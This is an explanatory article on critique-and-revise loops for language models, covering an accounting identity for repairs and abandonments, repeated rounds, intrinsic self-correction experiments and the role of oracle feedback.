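# Where errors arise when language models critique and revise answers

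## How a critique-and-revise loop works and where it can fail

A critique-and-revise loop is meant to improve the answers of a language model (a program that generates text). The model answers a question, the same model or another one comments on the answer, and the first model writes a new version using the comments. The loop can run once or many times. Much of its appeal is that it needs no retraining. Researchers have tried it mostly on mathematics and computer code, where they can check the result. But the new version may be worse than the first, and experiments have often found that a model gains nothing from reviewing its own reasoning.

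The author is the model that writes and rewrites the answer; papers also call it the generator, solver or executor. The critic, also called the reviewer or verifier, is the model that judges the answer and comments on it. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), an early survey, defines the critic as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns feedback, and the reviser as a function that takes the question, answer and feedback and returns a new answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) divides the process into initial response, feedback and refinement. Neither scheme guarantees that the feedback is true or that the reviser uses it.

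### One problem through the loop

Pens come in packs of three for $2. Maya buys 12 pens and has one coupon worth $1 off the whole bill. What does she pay? Four packs cost $8, and the coupon brings that down to $7.

Suppose the author multiplies 12 by $2, subtracts the coupon and answers $23. The critic reads the question and the answer and writes that $2 is the price of a pack, not of a pen. The author then reads the question, its own draft and the critique, and answers $7. This correction depended on the critic noticing the error, the author acting on the comment, and the new calculation being right.

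### Who plays the critic

In the simplest arrangement, one model both critiques and revises, using different prompts. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, prompt a single model first as generator, then as critic, then as corrector. This is called intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information, such as test results, search results or feedback from a second model. Some experiments add an oracle, which correctly signals whether the model's answer is right without revealing the right answer. Because the critic no longer has to judge whether the answer is right, these experiments provide little evidence about intrinsic self-correction.

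The critic can also be a separate model, stronger or weaker than the author. In debate, several agents exchange answers and comment on one another's, so each acts as both author and critic. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared three arrangements on 4,181 competition problems, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A single agent with retries solved 78.8%, a pipeline of planner, executor and reviewer solved 85.2%, and three peers who had to agree unanimously on an answer solved 89.2%. An evaluator checked each submitted answer and allowed retries after failures, so even the single agent had external feedback.

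### The tree of outcomes

In each pass through the loop, the starting answer is right or wrong, the critic accepts or rejects it, the author keeps or changes it, and a changed answer is right or wrong.

| First answer | Critic | Author | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23 (wrong) | accepts | keeps $23 | missed error, answer stays wrong |
| $23 (wrong) | accepts | changes to $7 | missed error, but repair |
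| $23 (wrong) | accepts | changes to $8 | missed error and miscorrection |
| $23 (wrong) | rejects: "$2 buys a pack" | keeps $23 | sound critique, no uptake |
| $23 (wrong) | rejects: "$2 buys a pack" | changes to $7 | repair |
| $23 (wrong) | rejects: "$2 buys a pack" | changes to $8, forgetting the coupon | miscorrection |
| $7 (right) | accepts | keeps $7 | right answer kept |
| $7 (right) | accepts | changes to $8 | abandonment |
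| $7 (right) | rejects: "the coupon applies to each pack" | keeps $7 | false rejection, resisted |
| $7 (right) | rejects: "the coupon applies to each pack" | changes to $4 | false rejection, then abandonment |

A missed error is a wrong answer that the critic accepts, and a false rejection is a right answer that the critic declares wrong. Uptake is the share of critiques after which the author changes its answer in the way the critique proposes. A repair turns a wrong answer into a right one, a miscorrection turns it into a different wrong one, and an abandonment turns a right answer into a wrong one. Programming tasks add two branches, since one correct program can replace another. The table also simplifies the critic's part, because a critic can correctly reject $23 but give a bad reason, such as that the coupon was worth $2, which makes its advice useless.

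These branches occur in real transcripts. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer model used an argument about the nine-point circle to reject 17, the correct answer to a geometry problem, and the author model complied and changed the answer to 7.

In the rows where the author changes an answer that the critic has accepted, the author may be re-solving, which means answering the question afresh in the second pass without using the draft or the critique. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked Claude-3-Haiku to judge 148 of its own wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems, and the model called only 15 of them incorrect. When asked in a separate prompt to check and correct the same solutions, it repaired 43. At least 28 of those repairs were therefore to solutions it had accepted when asked only to judge them.

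Abandonment needs similar care, because an author can spoil a good answer without a critique. Capitulation is abandonment caused by a mistaken critique, so measuring it requires a control run without that critique. An experiment in Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* (2026) shows how much the control can matter. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs, all of which had passed their tests. It broke 28 when given only the task and the program, and 100 when Reitich added helper text written by a Mistral model. The helper text was not a critique, so this is not strictly capitulation, but without the control, all 100 failures would have been attributed to the text.

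### The accounting identity

However many branches the tree has, only two kinds of event change the number of right answers: repairs add to it and abandonments subtract from it. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the loop repairs, and d the share of right answers that it abandons. Wrong answers make up 1 − A of the total, so the new accuracy is

$$A' = A + r(1-A) - dA.$$

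This relation follows from counting and holds for any loop. It implies that the same loop can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many answers are right at first. A loop with r = 0.30 and d = 0.05 corrects 30% of wrong answers and abandons 5% of right ones. If 50 out of 100 answers are right at first, it corrects 15 errors and loses 2.5 right answers, so accuracy rises from 50% to 62.5%. If 90 are right at first, it corrects 3 of the 10 errors and loses 4.5 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%.

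Gains and losses cancel when r(1 − A) = dA, which gives the break-even accuracy

$$A^* = \frac{r}{r+d}.$$

The loop breaks even when first accuracy equals r/(r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and d is the share of right answers it makes wrong. With r at 0.30 and d at 0.05, that is about 86%. The loop raises accuracy below this point and lowers it above, even though the skill of each role stays the same. Reitich expresses this as a ratio: for the loop to help, r must be more than 3 times d when first accuracy is 75%, and more than 19 times d when it is 95%.

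Two cases among the 29 open-weight models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) show how the effect of revision depends on the accuracy of the first answers. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no reading questions, repaired 35.0% of its errors and abandoned 5.4% of its right answers. At those rates, repairs and abandonments would balance at a starting accuracy of about 86.5%. The model started at 89.3% and lost 1.1 points, with 122 repairs against 159 abandonments. Llama-3.1-8B, on the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, also repaired 35.0% of its errors and abandoned 19.1% of its right answers, yet it gained 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. That starting accuracy is suspiciously low, since the older Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 71.0% on the same benchmark in an earlier study. Some of the "errors" may have been answers that broke off early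 or that the scoring program could not read.

The earlier study, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), sorted answers into the same four cases, by whether they were right or wrong before and after revision. Its "confidence level" is 1 − d and its "critique score" is r. It also found that prompts that improve one rate tend to worsen the other. Simply asking Llama3-8B-Instruct the GSM8K question again gave r = 44.9% and d = 8.3%, while a prompt that urged it to look for errors raised r to 47.9% but d to 22.3%. Under the identity, the model's accuracy goes from 71% to 78% with the first prompt and from 71% to 69% with the second.

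*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) includes a test of Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which one model drafts, comments and rewrites, on 680 pairings of a model with a problem. Self-Refine corrected 17.3% of the 393 wrong first answers and changed 4.5% of the 287 right ones to wrong ones, raising accuracy by 8.1 points to 50.3%. Much of that gain came from the low starting accuracy. At the same rates, revision would lower accuracy if more than about 79% of first answers were right.

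The identity can also include the critic's verdict. If the author revises only what the critic rejects, r is the share of errors the critic catches multiplied by the share of those the author then fixes, and d is the rate of false rejection multiplied by the rate at which the author accepts those rejections. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) use this form in *The Calibration Floor*, with a threshold on the model's confidence in place of a critic. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applies a version to statements of molecular formulas, 22% of which were wrong at first. The checker caught 82% of the errors and revision fixed 97% of those, which predicts a remaining error rate of 4.5%; the observed rate was 4%. But the reviser was given the correct reference value, so the 97% doesn't show how often an author would succeed if it had to find the fix itself.

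### Repeated rounds

If one round helps, it is tempting to run more. Suppose r and d stay the same in every round. Subtracting A* from both sides of the identity gives

$$A_{t+1} - A^* = (1-r-d)(A_t - A^*),$$

so each round multiplies the distance from break-even by 1 − r − d, which is 0.65 in the running example. Accuracy that starts at 50% goes to 62.5%, 70.6% and 75.9%. Accuracy that starts at 90% goes to 88.5%, 87.5% and 86.9%. Both approach 86%. The loop does not come to rest there: out of 1,000 answers it goes on repairing about 43 and abandoning about 43 in every round.

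Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same curve in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it. They measured first accuracy and the two rates in a single round, used those three numbers to predict the next rounds, and compared the prediction with five real rounds. The predicted curves lay close to the measured ones across selected pairings of eight models (among them Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4 Turbo) and eight benchmarks. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, they also set the starting accuracy by hand, from 0% to 100%, and accuracy moved toward the same limit each time. An oracle that stops the loop at the first right answer makes d zero and raises the limit to 100%. The prompt "Are you sure?" pushed the limit below the model's first accuracy, so every further round lowered accuracy.

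This is good evidence for the formula within a narrow setting. The prompt in the main tests only repeated the question, so the loops contained no written critique. In each round the model saw only the latest answer, which is why the theory treats the rates on any one question as constant.

Across a whole benchmark, the repair rate tends to fall with each round because the easy errors are fixed first. Imagine 100 wrong answers, of which 50 are slips that the model repairs 60% of the time and 50 are misunderstandings that it never repairs. The first round fixes 30 of the 100. The second starts with 20 slips and 50 misunderstandings and fixes 12 of the 70, or 17%, although the chance of fixing each remaining error has not changed. Measured loops often show such a decline. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), the share of image tasks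 solved at least once rose from about 62% on the first attempt to 70% by the second, 75% by the third and 79% by the fifth. The second attempt therefore solved about a fifth of the remaining tasks, and the last two solved about 8% each. Li found that DeepSeek-Chat stopped improving after one round of reflection, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-3-Haiku kept fixing errors through three.

*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) addresses this by estimating the two rates separately for each question and adding a margin for whatever its model leaves out. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2025) also analyzes each question separately. It argues that a weak critic can still solve a hard problem if the loop runs long enough and each revision is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. With a majority vote over many long runs, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved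 5 of 9 competition problems that a vote over single answers had failed to solve.

The rates also depend on what the revising model is given in each round. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repair faulty programs and forced it to keep revising. After the first revision, 82.0% of the programs were correct. After the second, only 67.3% were, although the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%. These figures imply that the second revision repaired at most 15% of the programs still broken and broke roughly a fifth of the working ones. In a companion test, Qwen2.5-14B broke 4 of 135 correct programs when given a test report on the current code, and 34 of 135 when the report described an earlier, faulty version.

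Liu and colleagues examine a loop that ends after five consecutive approvals or ten consecutive rejections. Two constant rates cannot describe such a loop, because what happens next depends on the run of verdicts so far as well as on whether the current answer is right.

### What final accuracy cannot show

A before-and-after comparison gives only the difference between the number of errors repaired and the number of correct answers abandoned. Reitich works through a result that Huang and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2024, in which one round of self-review took the model from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. These totals are consistent with anything from no errors repaired and 8 correct answers abandoned to all 9 errors repaired and 17 correct answers abandoned.

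Counting how many answers change between right and wrong can mislead if the count compares only the first and last answers to each question. In *BiVerify* (2026), a study of a method for checking mathematical solutions, 288 wrong first answers became right at some stage, but 27 of them were wrong again by the end. Comparing only the first and last answers would make those 27 look like errors that the loop never fixed.

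Some transitions occur because a scoring program can read only one of the two answers, not because the model changed its answer. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from those in which the program could read both. With Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, apparent gains reached 27.5 points, but changes between two readable answers contributed a net zero in all five settings. The second pass had mostly given the model another chance to state its answer in a form the program could read. Five settings is a small sample, but smaller models showed the same pattern.

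A genuine gain does not prove that the critique caused it. Bilal and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% on 500 mathematics problems by majority vote over eight answers, and 58.0% when it critiqued and corrected each answer before the vote. The same procedure without the critique step still reached 55.6%.

Knowing r and d exactly does not identify the faulty step, because r is a product and different factors can give the same value. For example, r is 0.30 if the critic catches 40% of errors and the author acts on every critique and succeeds 75% of the time. It is also 0.30 if the critic catches every error but the author acts on only 40% of critiques, with the same success rate, or if the critic catches 75% of errors and the author always acts but gets the new answer right 40% of the time. A critic that caught more errors would improve the first loop but not the second. Loops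 with identical scores can therefore have different bottlenecks, where the bottleneck is the role whose improvement would raise final accuracy most while the other role stays the same.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison of protocols on gpt-oss-120b, records of the intermediate steps show that the pipeline with a dedicated reviewer repaired 11.0% of its wrong first candidates. For another 40.2%, the author model tried a revision that failed, and for the remaining 48.8%, it did not use the available critique.

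## What happens when a model reviews its own reasoning without outside help

When a model writes and critiques an answer without outside help, any gain or loss comes from the model itself. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 led to the view, standard for several years, that models can correct their reasoning but cannot judge it. The measurements hold up fairly well, but they don't establish this view, and later experiments only partly fit it.

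### The 2023 experiment

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked how far earlier successes in self-correction had depended on access to the correct answers. They prompted the model for an answer with reasoning, then told it to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then asked it to improve its answer based on those problems. One round of self-correction therefore takes three calls to the model, and two rounds take five.

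The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 everyday-knowledge questions with five options each) and HotpotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts, which the models answered from memory). GPT-3.5-Turbo answered all of them, and GPT-4 answered 200 from each of the two larger sets. In one version of the loop, the model decided whether to keep its answer, while in the other, an oracle ended the loop as soon as the answer was right.

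| Model and benchmark | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Up to two reviews, stopped by oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

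Without the oracle, no score rose above its starting point. The largest drop was on CommonSenseQA, where one review halved GPT-3.5's accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that benchmark are usually related to the question, so a model looking for problems can easily find a reason to switch. Llama-2-70B-chat fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two reviews.

Asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried milder wordings, and with one of them GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K, or one question out of 200. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) removed every word that hinted at a right or wrong answer and set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. GPT-4-Turbo's average score across their benchmarks fell from 89.1% to 80.5%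 with the "find problems" prompts but rose to 89.7% with the neutral ones. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 73.8% to 62.1% with the "find problems" prompts and rose to 74.8% with the neutral ones. Most of the drop in scores in these tests therefore came from the prompts. With neutral prompts, self-review raised scores by only about a point or less, so it was mostly harmless rather than useful.

Huang and colleagues also argued that because a review loop makes several calls to the model, it should be compared with other methods that use the same number of calls. They tested this on debate, not self-review. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo that read one another's answers scored 83.2% after six responses and 83.0% after nine. A majority vote over independent answers scored 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine, while a single answer scored 76.7%. Self-review probably compares even worse.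 GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% after one round of review, which takes three calls, while a vote over three answers scored 82.5%, although the two tests used slightly different versions of the model.

Some of the earlier gains came from poor first prompts. In one task, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original first prompt did not clearly require all of them. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

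### Planning and graph colouring

Multiple-choice questions make any loop that allows retries look better than it is, because a model that never repeats an answer must eventually reach the right option. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) instead uses problems with many possible answers, testing GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it must find a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a required order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its words disguised. A short program can check any answer to these problems.

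Stechly and colleagues first had GPT-4 criticize its own answers for up to 15 rounds. They then replaced it as critic with a sound checker, a program that never misjudges an answer, and varied how much the feedback revealed. Finally, they removed the critique and gave GPT-4 only the original question, repeatedly, until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Checker: "wrong" only | Checker: first error named | No critique, 15 attempts | No critique, 25 attempts |
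|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Performance on graph colouring collapsed because the loop kept discarding correct answers and ended on worse ones. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings.

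On three of the four kinds of problem, asking GPT-4 the same question again did about as well as giving it a critique, and did better with 25 attempts. The extra attempts use less compute than they might seem to, because the prompt does not accumulate earlier failures. Without the checker, they helped little, and a majority vote over 15 answers changed each of the four scores by no more than two points. Most of the benefit on these three kinds of problem therefore came from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognize a correct one.

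Blocksworld is an exception, because the content of the critique mattered and GPT-4 could use it. GPT-4 scored 87% when told the first faulty move in its plan, compared with 60% when told only that the plan was wrong and 68% when given 15 attempts without any critique. Blocksworld is also the only kind of problem on which GPT-4's own criticism helped.

### The conditions in the 2024 survey

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* helped explain these conflicting results. It found no convincing case, in general tasks, of a model correcting itself with feedback it had produced from a prompt alone. Success required one of three conditions. The answer could be unusually easy to check, like a list of politicians born in New York, where each name can be checked separately. The feedback could come from a reliable outside source, such as a program that runs the code. Or developers could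 train the model to correct itself, often with more than 100,000 examples of feedback.

The survey also defines a fair test of intrinsic self-correction as one that starts from the best first answer the model can give with the same information and never uses the correct answer to decide when to revise. Several well-known positive results did not meet this standard. Reflexion, a 2023 method, generated its feedback on HotpotQA by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Some of Self-Refine's initial prompts contained mislabeled worked examples, while its revision prompts gave proper instructions.

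The survey concluded that the bottleneck is producing feedback, because models revise well when feedback is reliable but seldom produce reliable feedback on their own work. Huang and colleagues had reached a similar view, writing that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

### Models and people under one protocol

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had models and people answer a question, then showed them the question again with an earlier answer and had them choose whether to keep that answer. The models were Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The people were crowdworkers without special expertise, usually four or five per question.

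In the first of the three tasks, MalAlgoQA, the model receives a mathematics problem, an answer that may be wrong, and four lines of reasoning, and must pick the reasoning that leads to that answer. In the second, it predicts the rating from 1 to 10 that goes with a film review. In the third, TISER, it answers questions about the order of events.

On MalAlgoQA, people improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. DeepSeek-R1 gained half a point, and the other four models lost between 0.1 and 1.4 points. On film ratings, people's mean squared error fell by 17.8%, while every model's error rose, by 5.1% for Mistral Large and by as much as 29.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On TISER, people gained 1.8 points, and the models' changes ranged from −1.6 to +1.2 points. Two later models also declined on MalAlgoQA. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

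The contrast between models and people may partly reflect how each was tested. The second prompt presented the draft as another annotator's work for the model to agree or disagree with, which encourages changes. When Tao and colleagues asked for a change only where there was a specific error, the models' losses on film ratings shrank but did not disappear. The published agreement figures for people combine revisions of their own answers with revisions of other people's. If the accuracy figures do the same, part of the human gain may come from seeing someone else's answer.

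Tao and colleagues also had each model answer again without seeing its draft, and repeated the comparison ten times. Accuracy on MalAlgoQA and TISER was nearly the same with or without the draft, as one would expect if the models were re-solving the questions when they reviewed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, since seeing the draft lowered its accuracy by 2.0 points on MalAlgoQA and raised it by 1.8 points on TISER. Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly from its draft, but by their own tests this TISER gain is significant.

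On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 times on film ratings. Tao and colleagues take the higher ratios as evidence of error detection, but solving the questions again from scratch can also produce them. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses at random between two answers on the other 20, getting 10 of those right. If it answers all 100 again in the same way, it will on average change 5 of its 10 wrong answers and 5 of its 90 right ones. It then changes wrong answers nine times as often as right ones without detecting any errors, and its accuracy stays at 90%. The ratio would be evidence of detection only if it exceeded the one the same model produces when it cannot see its draft.

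### Where self-review helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, compared tasks instead of looking for a general verdict. Their clearest success was on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make every clause of a logical formula true. A model can check a proposed solution one clause at a time. On 234 formulas, one review raised every model's score:

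| Model | First answer | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 42 of its 57 errors and kept all its right answers. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it corrected 20% of its wrong answers but abandoned 38% of its right ones. At those rates, corrections and new errors cancel out when initial accuracy is about 34%. The model started near that point, so its accuracy barely changed, falling from 35.0% to 34.5%.

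Within that collection, the average change after review across the five models ranged from a gain of 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles to a loss of 4.3 points on film recommendations. Stav and colleagues had two other models score each of 23 kinds of task for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. Tasks that scored higher on either measure tended to gain more from review, with a rank correlation of 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning.

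This agrees with the survey's first condition, with the qualification that an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. A program can check a graph colouring as easily as a satisfiability solution, yet GPT-4 rejected nearly every valid colouring.

These gains also lack a comparison with voting or with answering the question again. For the open-ended tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt asked for an exact short answer, so some models may not have reasoned at length until the critique. Some of the multiple-choice gains may come from guessing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, the score expected from random guessing on questions with five options.

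### Research decisions

The evidence from current models is worse for questions that nobody can check clause by clause. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collects 248 decisions from research projects in which AI agents did the work and senior scientists corrected them. For each decision, a model reads the project's files and chooses between the agent's original plan and the plan based on the scientist's correction. Five models (GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5) made every choice twice, once with the plans in each order. They then reconsidered each choice in two rounds without being told whether it was right.

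Over 2,480 choices, the first review fixed 422 errors and introduced 302, raising average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. The second fixed 264 and introduced 305, lowering accuracy to 42.3%.

The first review looks useful only because most initial choices were wrong. It changed about 28% of the wrong choices and 31% of the right ones, so switching plans at random would have done no worse. The second review changed 19% of the wrong choices and 28% of the right ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 52.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.7% after the second. That one model accounts for about 113 of the 120 net repairs in the first review and more than the entire net loss in the second.

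These rates may not generalize. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept cases on which the models' answers varied, which partly explains both the low accuracy and the frequent switching. Each case also had only two options, so the models could correct a wrong choice by switching to the other one, without having to devise a better plan.

A second review can reverse a correction made by the first. In one case, a small language model had scored zero on several groups of coding tasks, and according to a project note, the scoring program was not at fault. Claude Opus 5 accepted the note and chose to test a larger model. In its first review, it doubted the note and correctly decided to check the scoring. In its second, it returned to testing the larger model, relying on a claim that the project's own code contradicts.

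### What oracle labels prove

The view that models can correct but not judge rests on an argument that is easier to test when written out:

1. A model that reviews its own answers without help gains nothing.
2. The same model gains when an oracle identifies its wrong answers.
3. The two loops differ only in who judges the answer.
4. So the model can correct its errors once it knows about them, and what it lacks is judgment.

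The first premise holds for many tasks but fails for satisfiability problems. The third is false because an oracle, besides judging answers well, prevents the model from revising right answers and allows extra attempts only on wrong ones. Even a model with no ability to correct its answers would benefit from this.

Guessing shows how much. Suppose a share A of first answers is right, each question has n options, and the model gets k more attempts at each question it got wrong, never repeating an option. If it guesses blindly and the oracle stops it at the right answer, its expected accuracy is

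$$A + (1-A)\,\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

GPT-3.5 initially answered 75.8% of CommonSenseQA questions correctly. Each question has five options, so two blind guesses among the remaining four whenever it was wrong would raise its accuracy to 87.9%. Huang and colleagues measured 89.7%, so guessing could account for 12 of the 14 points that the oracle added. GPT-4 did worse than guessing, correcting 7 of its 36 errors when two blind guesses per question would have corrected about 18. In this experiment the oracle only stopped the loop, and GPT-4 received no signal that an answer was wrong, so it may have kept some of its wrong answers.

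GSM8K's arithmetic problems are hard to answer correctly by blind guessing, but GPT-3.5 still repaired 35% of its errors on them. Huang and colleagues did not test how many it would have repaired by solving the same problems again from scratch. Stechly and colleagues ran that control on their own problems, and solving from scratch reproduced most of the gain on three of the four kinds of problem.

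Tao and colleagues ran a more direct test on MalAlgoQA. They told each model whether its answer was right and gave it one chance to respond. A model that dropped its rejected answer and guessed among the other three options would correct 33.3% of its errors. Llama-3.1-405B corrected 16.8%, Mistral Large 17.1%, GPT-4o 33.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and DeepSeek-R1 41.3%. All five kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers.

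GPT-4o scored 79.1% after reviewing its own answers and 86.5% with the oracle, but it fixed its errors only at the rate expected from guessing. The usual inference from such a difference, that the model has a hidden ability to correct errors, is therefore wrong here. Llama-3.1-405B started at 77.6% accuracy, which fell to 75.7% with self-review and rose to 81.6% with the oracle. Of the 5.9-point difference between those two results, 1.9 points only make up for the accuracy lost in self-review.

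Guessing is a demanding baseline because the remaining errors are on questions where the model favors a wrong answer, and it may rate a second wrong answer almost as highly. A low recovery rate also doesn't distinguish models that switch to another wrong answer from models that keep their first one. Still, the low rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can correct their errors and only need to be told that an answer is wrong. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar result from a different setup, in which researchers sent only wrong answers back to several models with a prompt to reflect. Accuracy on the second try never exceeded 10%, and the best performers were small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

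Huang and colleagues were more cautious than the argument above is, and warned that the oracle scores show only what an oracle can do. The survey's claim that models revise well rests largely on revision loops that use outside tools. But these tools give the model new information as well as judging its answer, since a code interpreter returns an error message and a search engine may return the missing fact.

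Oracle experiments show that better verdicts would raise accuracy even if the model writing the answers stayed the same. They do not show that this model corrects its errors well, or that a better one would help less than better verdicts. With perfect verdicts, GPT-4o still got 13.5% of the questions wrong, and nearly all of those were errors it had been told about and failed to fix.

### Whether a second look can add information

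Tao and colleagues offer a general explanation for the failure of self-review: without outside information, a model that rereads its own answer cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right one. The idea comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to language models. If X is the question, Y the right answer and Ŷ the model's answer, then

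$$I(\hat{Y};Y) \le I(X;Y),$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, a model's answer can reveal no more about the right answer than the question does.

How much the theorem limits self-review depends on the question. The problem about Maya's pens contains everything needed to work out that she pays $7, so a model that answers $23 has made a mistake with information it already has. For such questions the theorem allows perfect accuracy and does not rule out a better answer on a second attempt. A film review, by contrast, does not fully determine the rating its writer gave. Even a perfect reader would sometimes guess the rating wrong, and only further facts, such as the writer's other ratings, could help.

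The explanation would also wrongly rule out any benefit from thinking longer before the first answer. The model produces that answer from the question, so it too adds no information beyond the question about which answer is right.

What Tao and colleagues measured is not information in this sense. They define the gain from a revision as conditional mutual information, which can never be negative, and then report negative gains. Their estimate on MalAlgoQA compares how often the right answer appears in ten runs before and after revision:

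$$\Delta I = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

If the share of runs with the right answer rises from 50% to 80%, the gain is 0.68 bits. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this is accuracy on another scale. Accuracy can rise without new facts, and their crowdworkers who improved after rereading only their own answers may be an example.

Majority voting is the clearest example of a model improving its answers without outside information. Taking the most common of nine answers from GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 88.2%. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the relevant distinction that processing cannot create information the inputs lack, but more computation can give better access to the information they contain.

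Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues likewise see self-review as further step-by-step reasoning. When they asked GPT-3.5 for CommonSenseQA answers without reasoning, it scored 75.4%. Having it review those answers and reason before giving a verdict raised the score to 75.9%, the same as when it reasoned the first time. The difference is only seven questions, too few to prove the point, but it suggests that a review can make up for reasoning skipped in the first answer. However, *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-corrections were associated with lower accuracy in small instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

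Experiments are needed to tell whether self-review is worth the extra compute, compared with voting or a longer first attempt. Self-review is most likely to help when checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. For example, a model can check a solution to a satisfiability problem by reading each clause once, but it may have to search through many combinations to find one. Checking a film recommendation is not much easier than making one.

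## Critiques that miss errors or invent them

Researchers have most often blamed the critic when a critique-and-revise loop fails. A critique usually contains more than a verdict, and the critic can get one part right and another wrong.

### The parts of a critique

A full critique includes a verdict on whether the answer is right, the location of the error, an explanation of it and sometimes a fix. If the answer to the pen problem is given as $23, a critic might write that the answer is wrong, that the error is in multiplying 12 by $2, that $2 buys three pens rather than one, and that the author should count the packs first.

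A critique's verdict is false if it accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Its location is false if the step it names has no error, and its explanation is false if that step does not have the fault described. A fix is bad if following it would not produce a right answer. A critique is sound when its verdict, location and explanation are all true. The fix does not count toward soundness, because finding one is the job of the answer's author.

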